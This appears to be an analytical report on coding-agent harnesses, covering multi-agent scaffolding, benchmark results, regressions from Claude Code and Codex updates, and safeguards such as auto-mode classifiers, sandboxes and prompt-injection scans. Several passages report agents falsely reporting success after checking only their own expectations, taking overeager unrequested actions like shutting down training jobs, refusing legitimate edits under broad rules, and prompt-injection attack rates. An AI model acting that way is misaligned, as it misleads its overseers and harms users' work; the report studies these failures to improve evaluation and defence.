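A second agent wasn't much better. Each of the ten models reviewed 1,090 wrong and 1,090 correct pieces of work, and could write and run tests. On average they gave the right verdict 53% of the time. Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, accepted 77% of the wrong work and rejected 8% of the correct work. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40% of the wrong work, but it also rejected 58% of the correct work. The agent that made each mistake had already missed it, so reviewers should do better on more obvious faults. Still, a team that adds an untested reviewing agent may get little protection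 or many false alarms.

### Anthropic's case for a larger harness

Anthropic makes the best-known case for extra scaffolding on long tasks in posts from November 2025 and March 2026. The first post is about projects too large for one context window. In these projects, Anthropic says, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before" (quoted in VentureBeat).

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* describes a solution with two roles. An initializer agent sets up the project in the first session and breaks the specification into a list of tasks. In every later session, a coding agent works on one feature and then writes notes in a file named `claude-progress.txt`. The notes and the saved history of changes let the agent in the next session quickly see what is done.

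In the post of March 2026, *Harness design for long-running application development*, an engineer at Anthropic describes a larger harness with three roles:

- The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, but leaves technical details open so that an early mistake doesn't spread.
- The generator builds the program, one feature at a time.
- The evaluator opens the running program in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and reports faults.

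The generator worked in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed on the criteria for finished work and how to test them. The sprint for a game's level editor had 27 of these criteria. If the work fell below a set threshold on any of the evaluator's grading criteria, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults to correct.

The engineer gave Claude Opus 4.5 a one-sentence request for a program for making simple video games, running it once as a single agent and once in the full harness. According to a blog summary by yx-yan, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games didn't respond to the keyboard. The harness's program had many more features and its games worked, although the character sank into a platform and one level had a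 wall too high to jump.

Newer models then made parts of the harness unnecessary.

| Part of the harness | Why Anthropic added it | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets, which replace a long session with a fresh one and a handover note | Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it approached its context limit | Dropped with Opus 4.5 |
| Sprints | Opus 4.5 needed the work in smaller pieces | Dropped with Opus 4.6 |
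| Evaluator after every sprint | It caught serious faults throughout the build | Moved to the end of the build with Opus 4.6 |
| Planner | Without it, the generator attempted too little | Kept |

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the context resets had become "dead weight" on Opus 4.5. More generally, it says each part of a harness reflects an assumption that the model can't do something, and a better model can make that assumption false. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) repeats this and treats deciding what to remove as part of the job. The March post suggests using the evaluator only when a task is beyond what the model does reliably alone.

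The engineer used Opus 4.6 and the simpler harness to build a music production program, which took about four hours and cost $124. The generator worked for more than two hours without sprints, and the evaluator still found important gaps. For example, the record button switched on and off but captured no sound, and users couldn't drag clips along the timeline.

These are Anthropic's own case studies, and it sells the models they use. The game comparison is based on one run of each setup, and the person who built the harness judged the results. The single agent's game objectively failed to respond to the keyboard, but one run can't show how often a single agent would make that mistake.

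The comparison also can't separate the effect of the harness from the effect of spending more money. The single agent stopped after 20 minutes, and nobody told it to keep testing and improving the program until it had spent $200. Telling it to open the program and try it might have revealed the keyboard fault. The post gives no single-agent result for the music program. It also gives no result for Opus 4.5 with only the sprints removed, so the sprints may never have been needed.

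### Building software from scratch

Two newer benchmarks test agents more systematically on building large programs. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an empty folder, a product description and a list of the commands and functions the program had to provide. The agents had two hours to build each of 17 programs, and a program counted only if it passed every hidden test.

Four of the models ran in two harnesses each. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks in Codex and 12 in its other harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 in OpenCode and 11 in its other harness. Each three-task gap is 18 percentage points, much larger than most harness effects on single bug fixes in earlier sections.

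However, each combination ran only once. If an agent had an 80% chance of solving each task, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 tasks, so a gap of three tasks isn't unusual. Yang and colleagues say the pairs aren't a controlled comparison of harnesses. These two models also had the highest scores in the study, and luck probably contributed to those scores.

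There are still good reasons to think the harness could matter here. Of the 172 failed runs, 51 never received a complete set of test results, for example because the agent ran out of time or stopped without submitting, and a harness can affect both. Of the other 121, 95 passed at least 90% of the hidden tests. A small improvement in checking could therefore turn many failures into successes, but a little bad luck could also turn successes into failures.

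In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) built longer tasks from larger steps. Each of the 69 tasks has 5 to 15 steps, and each step is a substantial request with its own time limit of two to four hours. In one task, the agent builds an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then upgrades it for each later version up to 5.5. The agent always continues from its own code, and it solves the task only if every step earns full credit.

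Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest solve rate of the nine models, at 18.5%, and 38 of the tasks were never solved by any model. Zeng and colleagues found that failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking the work only against their own expectations. In BOBA-Bench, agents also submitted wrong work after their own tests passed.

These steps are harder than the requests in BOBA-Bench. The tasks average 8.3 steps, so the compounding formula implies that a model with an 18.5% success rate fails roughly 18% of steps, while the same model failed about 3% of requests in BOBA-Bench. The estimate ignores differences between tasks, and some steps are unusually strict. In the 18 optimization tasks, for instance, the agent has to make the code faster than the reference solution does.

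The main results of *Multi-step SWE* compare models, so they don't show whether a different harness would help. They do show that a harness has plenty of room to help, more than it has on single bug fixes that the best models nearly always get right.

### Why the answers differ

BOBA-Bench didn't test most of what Anthropic built. Opus 5.5 used about 11 model calls per request and GLM-5.3-Flash about 37, so the sessions were too short for context resets or better compaction to make much difference. The agents didn't know that more requests would follow, and none of the harnesses had instructions to leave progress notes. The comparison shows that switching to another general-purpose harness didn't help, but it doesn't show whether a harness designed for long projects would.

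Some evidence suggests that memory matters. Fable 5 got every request right in 66% of chains when Cuadron and Gupta kept each chain in one conversation, but in 36% when they started a fresh conversation for each request. The gap was 11 to 16 points for GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6. Cuadron and Gupta warn against treating results from the two setups as interchangeable, and differences in grading or model settings may explain part of the gap. If the loss of memory causes some of it, good notes between sessions might recover part of the loss, though the notes could go out of date.

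The requests were also very different. A typical request in BOBA-Bench had a description of about 490 words, which leaves little for a planner to add. Anthropic's engineer began with a single sentence, which the planner expanded into a specification for a game program with 16 features. The larger specification explains much of why the result was much richer, and a developer who writes a detailed request might get the same benefit without a planner.

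The two studies also used reviewing agents differently. The reviewers in BOBA-Bench had to find subtle mistakes with general instructions. Anthropic's evaluator had a list of criteria for the program and looked for missing or broken features, which are easier to notice. At first, the evaluator found real problems but approved the work anyway, so the engineer rewrote its instructions several times. Claude models were similarly lenient as reviewers in BOBA-Bench, where nobody had tuned them.

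A fairer test would give a single agent and a multi-agent harness the same budget on the same long tasks, and repeat each run several times. It would also include a single agent with the evaluator's browser and list of criteria, because these may have helped more than the extra agents did. None of these studies made that comparison.

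## What happens when the harness of a product in use is changed?

The experiments described so far tested harnesses that stayed the same. In daily use, a harness keeps changing, because most coding agents update themselves or press users to update them. A developer may find that an agent has become worse even though nothing in the project has changed, and will often blame the model. In spring 2026, Anthropic traced weeks of such complaints to three changes in Claude Code. The best controlled evidence comes from Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who ran 35 releases of Qwen Code with the same model.

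### How often harnesses change

Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted the releases of five open-source harnesses between March 2025 and February 2026. For comparison, they also counted the releases of two ordinary programming tools, the editor VS Code and GitHub's command-line program.

| Program | Releases per week | Commits per release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 18.0 | 13 |
| Codex | 12.4 | 7 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.3 | 14 |
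| Qwen Code | 10.0 | 14 |
| OpenHands CLI | 1.5 | 13 |
| VS Code | 0.8 | 421 |
| GitHub CLI | 0.6 | 52 |

These rates overstate how often an ordinary user gets a new version. Qwen Code had 288 releases in 201 days, but only about 44 seem to have been stable versions, or roughly 1.5 a week. The others were presumably nightly and preview builds.

The study leaves out Claude Code because its source isn't public, but its version numbers give a rough idea of how often Anthropic releases new versions. Version 2.1.27 was in use on 31 January 2026, and Anthropic reached 2.1.116 on 20 April. That is about eight versions a week if it skipped no numbers. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists two of them on consecutive days, 17 and 18 April.

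### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, attributes the complaints to these changes:

| Change | In force | Days | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Shorter waits |
| Deletion of old reasoning after a break | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | Cheaper, faster resumption |
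| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | 4 | Shorter output |

The first change, on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Anthropic had set the default to high when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, but some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the program.

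Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people left it at medium, so Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April. In this case the tests had detected a loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. A small average loss can also include a larger loss on hard tasks, where people are most likely to notice it.

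The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the session history so the model can later see why it made each edit. If a developer leaves a session idle for over an hour, the provider's cache expires, and the next request must process the whole history at full price. So Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning at that point and then keep new reasoning as usual.

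Instead, the harness deleted old reasoning on every later turn of the session, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the harness also discarded reasoning from the work in progress. The agent could still see what it had done, but had less and less record of why. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

The change was meant to make one request cheaper, but the bug probably also made many later requests more expensive. Each deletion changed the earlier history, so the cache no longer matched from that point on. At the prices used earlier in this report for GPT-5.6 Sol, 200,000 tokens of history cost 8 cents from the cache and 80 cents without it. Anthropic believes these cache misses explain separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

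Human and AI code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which tests can easily leave out. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions.

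A display change had already made users suspicious. In reply to one user's analysis, bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, wrote on Hacker News that hiding the reasoning on screen did not affect the reasoning itself. Anthropic didn't say in its report whether this was the display change that suppressed the bug.

Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. It later gave its automated code reviewer the faulty change and the other code needed to understand it. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran this test in hindsight on a single bug, and it released Opus 4.7 only after fixing that bug.

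A fault with an obvious symptom is much quicker to resolve. Anthropic's *Some users are experiencing memory leaks in Claude Code 2.1.27* (2026) records a bug that made the program use more and more memory. Anthropic announced at 20:18 UTC on 31 January that it had identified the problem, and declared it resolved 48 minutes later.

### The added word limits

Only the third change added an instruction. Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, which Anthropic says makes it better at hard problems but uses more output tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the new model, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

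Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss, and Anthropic shipped the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation, which the original tests hadn't included, showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

Anthropic does not explain how the limit had this effect. It might have cut useful reasoning between tool calls, although Opus 4.6, which writes less, was also affected. Anthropic had added the limit with the new model in mind, but it also applied to users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

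The evidence against this line is weaker than the widespread attention to it suggests. The 3% drop comes from one evaluation, and Anthropic doesn't say how many it ran, what the margin of error was, or whether the drop is relative or in percentage points. If a company runs enough evaluations, at least one will probably show a drop by chance. Two models had the same drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

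Anthropic also says that the line did harm "in combination with other prompt changes", but doesn't name those changes. Removing one line from a full prompt shows what that line does alongside all the others, so the line might be harmless in a different prompt. Removing it was still sensible, since the main downside was a wordier agent.

### How much of the decline do these changes explain?

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that symptoms varied widely depending on when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on. The caching bug affected only people who left a session idle, and those who did so in late March also had the lower effort setting by default. Anthropic says the overall effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation that was hard at first to distinguish from the usual complaints.

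The dates also rule out some explanations. The word limits were in force for only four days, so they can't have caused the complaints in March. None of the three changes was in force between 10 and 16 April, so any real decline in that week must have had another cause.

*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports more severe assessments from outside Anthropic. A senior AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security issues and task completion. It's unclear how the team combined these measures, and the figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 3%, which concerns one line of the prompt.

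Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These small differences between models provide almost no evidence about whether Claude Code declined.

According to Anthropic, developers who called the same models directly through its API saw no effect. If so, this is good evidence that the fault was in the harness. Willison (2026) concludes, in a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, that the problems users complained about were real and that the models didn't cause them.

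Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power. Anthropic did make all three changes to reduce waiting or token use, and it told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. It also says it never intentionally degrades its models. A company could make these changes as ordinary efficiency work and harm quality by mistake.

The first two changes reduced or deleted the model's reasoning, and they lasted much longer than the added line. The case is therefore stronger evidence that changing a harness is risky than that adding to a harness is risky.

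Anthropic has since promised to test every change to the system prompt on each model, release risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version. It also added guidance to its own CLAUDE.md file to ensure that changes meant for one model apply only to that model, which is another case of responding to a failure by adding an instruction.

### OpenAI's Codex investigations

OpenAI had looked into similar complaints half a year earlier, after users reported that Codex had become worse around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025. Tibo (2025) describes in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* how a team spent a week proposing possible causes and testing each one. OpenAI also moved all its employees to the same setup as its customers and removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of a program on or off.

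The team found several smaller problems but no single large cause. More sessions were using compaction, and results in evaluations got worse with each additional compaction in a session. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. A bug in token selection made some replies switch language mid-sentence, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The model also sometimes deleted and recreated a file after a failed edit, so an interruption could cause the file to be lost.

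OpenAI's evaluations found that two other possible causes, two months of prompt changes and the web search option, hadn't contributed to the decline. The team also tested every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onwards. Version 0.45, which improved the file-editing tool, performed as well as earlier versions while using about 10% fewer tokens, so a harness change can also save money without harming results.

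Codex users were also adding more MCP tools to their setups over time. Tibo recommends minimal setups and short, focused conversations "based on evals", but gives no figures from those evals. The advice fits the evidence on compaction, but it doesn't show how much harm an extra tool does.

The investigation missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traces it to a security measure that OpenAI added on 30 September 2025 and first released the next day in version 0.43. Programs that Codex started could receive different environment variables (settings inherited from the system) than they would in the developer's terminal. Some programs then switched to another way of working without reporting it.

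Fitch says the fault produced no clear error message and appeared only in release builds on machines with certain settings. That would explain why OpenAI didn't find it when testing every version since 0.40. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, more than three months after the faulty release, and OpenAI fixed it in version 0.80. The measure was a guardrail in the sense used here, but it affected only some machines, so it can't explain a general decline.

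A more recent case also depended on help from users. Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) reports that on 12 September 2026, OpenAI's head of product for Codex announced fixes for several defects behind complaints about Astra. The team had confirmed the defects by working with some of the users who had complained.

### Thirty-five releases with one model

These vendor accounts begin with complaints, so they can't show what a typical update does. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive stable releases of Qwen Code, from v0.0.10 to v0.10.3, whether or not anyone had complained about them. They left out one release with a known fault that disabled many of its tools.

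The researchers ran the model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, on their own server so that nobody could change it during the study. They selected 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified: 20 easy, 25 medium and five hard. Each release attempted every task twice, with up to ten minutes per attempt, for a total of 3,500 attempts.

The average pass rate was 30.5%, and individual releases ranged from 23% to 39%. Later releases didn't do significantly better (rank correlation 0.21, p = 0.23). With only 35 releases, though, the data are also consistent with a moderate upward trend.

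Much of the variation between releases was probably chance. Two runs of the same release gave different outcomes on 12.3% of tasks, which suggests that a release's average would vary by chance alone with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The best and worst of 35 identical releases would then be about 10 points apart. The actual gap was 16 points, so some releases probably did differ, but it is hard to tell which.

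Token use rose much more clearly, from an average of about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. Ben Sghaier and colleagues exaggerate when they describe this 71% increase as nearly double. When they gave every task equal weight, so that the longest ones didn't dominate, the increase was at most about 58%.

### Why token use grew

The researchers compared the first five releases with the last five. In the last five, the text sent at the first step, mainly the fixed preamble, was 8% longer, and the model took 18% more turns per task.

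These increases compound in the formula from the first section, NP + dN(N − 1)/2. The preamble term, NP, rises by 27% (1.08 × 1.18). The history term grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so it rises by about 39% (1.18²). The total should therefore rise by between 27% and 39%, depending on how much of it is history.

That explains only about half of the 71%. Each turn may also have added more text in later releases, for example because tools returned longer output. A few very long attempts could have had a similar effect, since an attempt with twice as many turns sends almost four times as much history.

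One update supports the idea that each turn carried more text. Between v0.2.3 and v0.3.0, token use rose from 259,000 to 599,600 per task, while tool calls rose only from 9.2 to 10.6. The pass rate also rose, from 26% to 33%. The update restructured how the program streams input and output and added support for more languages, including changes to the system prompt. Much of the growth therefore came in a single jump, whereas the ratchet habit would add small rules steadily.

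Failed attempts used 697,700 tokens on average, compared with 258,700 for successful ones. At the average pass rate, failures account for about 86% of all tokens used. A harness that keeps an agent working longer on tasks it can't solve would therefore raise costs substantially without changing the score.

### From v0.1.4 to v0.1.5

The developers of Qwen Code released v0.1.5 one day after v0.1.4. Both versions solved 26.0% of the tasks, but tokens per task rose from 216,600 to 329,900, or 52%, and tool calls from 7.3 to 10.6. (In their discussion, the researchers give the token increase as 139%, which doesn't match these figures.)

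The update combined six pull requests, two of which affected how the agent works. One, titled "Simplify and Improve Search Tools", rewrote the tools that search for files by name and for text inside files. The other changed how the harness formats tool output before sending it to the model. Either could have led the model to search more often or read more text each time. Nobody ran the release with only one of the two changes, so it's unclear which was responsible.

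Both changes passed all of Qwen Code's automated tests. The project has more than 300, which check, for example, that a search tool returns the right files. None of them runs the agent on a set of realistic tasks or sets a limit on tokens, so a search tool can pass every test even if it makes the agent search twice as much.

### Which changes went with better or worse results?

Releases in which new features made up more of the changed code had higher pass rates (correlation 0.44), but they also used more tokens and tool calls. The higher pass rates are evidence against the idea that adding to a harness generally makes it worse. Releases with a larger share of bug fixes used more tokens without solving more tasks. But token use fell by 26% in v0.1.2, when the developers repaired faulty compaction that had let the history grow without limit.

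The link between features and pass rates is fairly weak, and it disappears when the researchers look only at changes from one release to the next. The ratio of bug reports to feature requests correlates most strongly with the pass rate. More bug reports almost certainly don't make an agent better at programming, so these correlations are poor evidence about causes.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues also identified the two riskiest parts of the harness to change, which were the code that formats requests for the model and interprets its replies, and the code that manages the context. Changes to security features and to hooks and plug-ins seemed safer. This is plausible, because the two riskiest parts determine what the model reads at every step.

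However, the data hardly support this ranking. Ten components, nine kinds of change and three measures of quality give up to 270 correlations in each of two analyses. Chance alone would make about 13 of 270 significant at the usual 5% threshold, yet the researchers list only five in one analysis and six in the other. They say they corrected for multiple comparisons, but the p-values they list match uncorrected ones. They also interpret a negative correlation with the pass rate as harm when it involves the request-handling code, but as improvement when it involves the user interface.

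Their example of a risky change is also inconsistent. They blame a drop in the pass rate at v0.5.0 on a change to the request-handling code, but give that release's pass rate as 27% in one place and 32.5% in another.

The study's main results, rising token use and no clear gain in pass rate, are more reliable, but they come from one harness, one fairly weak model and 50 Python tasks. The developers may also have added features for newer models that the tested model couldn't use well. The ten-minute limit could have hidden some benefits, because an agent that takes more turns is more likely to run out of time.

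### Why ordinary tests miss a worse agent

Detecting a small loss takes many attempts. If outcomes vary as much as they did in the Qwen Code study, a team would need about 1,100 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop. The study had 100 attempts per release. Few teams that release several versions a week could run 1,100 attempts for each one.

Even when a score falls, it doesn't show what went wrong. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) recommend adding small tests of specific behaviour, such as whether the agent runs a project's tests before it reports that the work is done. Such a test takes few resources to run and points directly to the fault. The engineers advise tracking pass rates over batches of these tests, because one run may fail by chance.

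A test like this could have caught the Claude Code bug if somebody had thought to resume an idle session and check that later reasoning stayed in the history. It would have been less useful for catching the problem with the word limits, because the agent followed the instruction and the loss appeared only in code quality.

The company Cursor also measures what happens in real use. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz explain that new models and features give the harness more possible states and so more places for bugs, many of which show up only at scale. Cursor gives different users different versions of the harness at the same time and compares the results. One measure is the "keep rate", the share of the agent's code still in the project after a set time. A separate model checks users' replies for signs of trouble, such as a pasted error message.

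Cursor also tracks failed tool calls by tool and model. It treats every unexplained error as a bug in the harness and sends an alert if the rate of these errors gets too high. It also sends an alert when expected errors, such as a search timing out in a huge project, rise well above their usual level. In early 2026, the company reduced unexpected tool errors by about 90%.

Comparing versions on real users includes situations that testers forget, such as a session someone resumes after lunch. It can still miss serious damage, because a developer who doesn't notice a subtle fault will keep the code.

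## Can safeguards themselves cause failures?

Some layers of a harness are meant to stop an agent from deleting data, leaking secrets or helping an attacker. They can be worth having even if they make the agent slightly worse at programming. But they can also block harmless work, and some prevent less harm than they seem to.

### Approving without reading

Claude Code originally asked the developer for permission before running most commands or changing files, which can mean dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but they may do so simply because they prefer another design.

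In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the lower rate, but so could a higher share of quick clickers among the testers who reached 50 prompts.

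Anthropic tested the automatic classifier that now replaces most prompts on the same commands, and it blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it allowed, so requiring both kinds of approval would have helped little. But the testers had nothing of their own at risk and may have been less careful than at work. Also, a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands this one blocked in this study.

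Frequent permission prompts can also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips them.

### False alarms from automatic approval

In August 2026, Anthropic made this classifier, called auto mode, the default on most of its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works. The agent can read files and edit them inside the project without a check. For riskier actions, a separate model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool output, because these could mislead it. A quick first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a second stage reasons about whatever the first flagged.

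| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column is based on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff and the last on 1,000 artificial attempts. The middle column covers only 52 actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, so the true miss rate for both stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

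A false-alarm rate of 0.4% adds up over a long task. If it applies independently to each call, an agent has a 33% chance of at least one false block in 100 calls (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰) and an 87% chance in 500. Usually the agent only has to retry once, because the harness returns the reason for the block and the model finds another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running unattended, the harness ends the run instead. Three false blocks in a row are very unlikely to happen by chance, but a task that requires the blocked action may well run into the same refusal each time.

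The rate can be much higher in difficult cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review* summarises a stress test with 128 scenarios, which varied how much a request could affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions (19.8%) and missed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's authorisation (81%). These scenarios probably contain far more borderline actions than everyday work, so neither figure is a good estimate for an ordinary session.

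False alarms alone could explain another figure Anthropic reports, that about 10% of sessions at the company Gusto included a block. Anthropic calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked calls would include a block even if no agent did anything dangerous.

Auto mode does prevent some serious harm. In one incident at Anthropic, it stopped an agent from shutting down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. However, developers choose the mode themselves and may use the two modes for different work.

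The benefit also depends on the model. In tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections against agents, ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review reduced the attack success rate from 19.0% to 5.8%. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, so attacks tuned against the newer ones might succeed more often.

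No study compares the harm that auto mode prevents with the work it disrupts, but a rough calculation shows that a false block is a much bigger problem if the agent can't recover from it. Suppose a dangerous action takes eight hours to repair and a false block wastes one minute. With 0.4% false blocks and 83% of dangerous actions caught, the classifier saves time if more than about one in 100,000 calls is dangerous (0.004 × 1 / (0.83 × 480)). If each false block instead ruins an eight-hour overnight run, the threshold rises to about one in 200.

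### Warnings and blocking hooks

Claude Code also scans web pages, files and command output for prompt injections. If it finds any, it adds a warning that the model should treat the content as suspect and stick to what the user asked for. Anthropic gives no error rate for this scan. A false alarm could easily disrupt a task. For example, an installation guide consists of instructions, so it could be mistaken for an injection, and an agent that distrusts the guide may skip a necessary step.

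A broadly worded reminder can also make an agent refuse legitimate work. Suppose a harness adds "do not improve code that may be malicious" every time the agent opens a file. The rule is meant for malware, but the model may apply it to whatever file it just opened and refuse an ordinary edit. A precise reminder seems safer, since the specific rules Chen restored after compaction didn't make agents too cautious.

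A hook that blocks an action can trap the agent in a loop. For example, a team might add a hook that stops the agent from finishing until every test passes. If one test needs a local server that the sandbox forbids, no correct change to the code will make it pass. The agent may keep editing and trying to finish until it runs out of money or time, or it may damage working code. A hook like this needs a limit on repeated blocks, as auto mode has. Conflicting restrictions, such as Claude Code's plan-mode rules, can also leave an agent stuck.

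### What a sandbox breaks

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presents sandboxing as a solution to approval fatigue. The harness blocks commands from changing files outside the project or contacting unapproved servers, instead of asking the user about each command. Even an agent under an attacker's influence can then do only limited damage. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.

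Many ordinary programming tools need more access than a sandbox allows. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a page of the Claude Code manual, lists Docker, which runs programs in containers, as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. Tools also need the user's approval before they contact a new server. Docker makes sandboxes for agents too, and its *Troubleshooting* page has an entry for failed connections over SSH, which many developers use to reach their servers.

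The error messages often point to the wrong cause. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting*, a catalogue from an open-source project, includes these examples:

| Symptom | Cause |
|---|---|
| A test reports that a network address is already in use | The sandbox stops the test from connecting to its own local server |
| GitHub's command-line tool reports a bad certificate or a missing login | The sandbox blocks the macOS services that check certificates and store logins |
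| A container tool lists no virtual machines although one is running | The sandbox hides the folder with the machine's records |
| Git can't find the key for signing a commit | The sandbox hides the folder with the key |

An agent that treats such a message as accurate may try to fix working code, wasting steps much as Kimi-K3 did in the wrong Python environment.

In another case, two safeguards each work alone but fail together. Some developers sign their commits with a hardware key that they have to touch, and Magpie supplies a program that reminds them to touch it. If the sandbox hides that program from Git, every commit the agent attempts fails. Magpie has responded to such problems by adding more layers, including a skill that tests for known faults and a hook that recognises the misleading messages and points to the explanation. The catalogue documents real failures but doesn't show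 how often an ordinary user would encounter them.

Stronger isolation can cause larger failures. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside, which let the agent still respond and help find the fault. The isolation also prevented customers' security software from monitoring what happened inside the virtual machine.

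Developers of a harness also have to decide what happens if the sandbox can't start. According to the May 2026 manual, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox, though a team can set it to stop instead. The command-line version of Devin, another coding agent, refuses to start. The first approach can leave a team unprotected if nobody reads the warning, while the second can stop all work because a system tool is missing.

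### A weaker model in the middle of a task

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that pass some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic said in its launch post that it had tuned them cautiously and they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

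Fable 5's safeguards were meant to prevent attackers from using the model to break into computer systems or develop biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company chose to block almost all biology questions at first because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. An update in August reduced biology-related switches by about 85%, so most of the original switches were unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard.

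Safeguards can switch a conversation to a weaker model even when the developer has typed nothing suspicious. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model. If the developer changes back, the text that caused the switch may still be in the history and trigger another one. Developers can choose to have the conversation pause instead, but an agent working overnight would then sit idle until morning.

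The effect of safeguards on results seems to depend heavily on the type of work. Mercor, which runs the coding benchmark APEX-SWE, compared the original Fable 5 with a version that Anthropic re-released with added safeguards. Scores for integration tasks fell from 61.3% to 59.3%, but scores for debugging from the records of a running system fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. A classifier may mistake a failing server's records for signs of an attack, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this. The re-released model still scored 9.5 points higher than Opus 4.8 overall.

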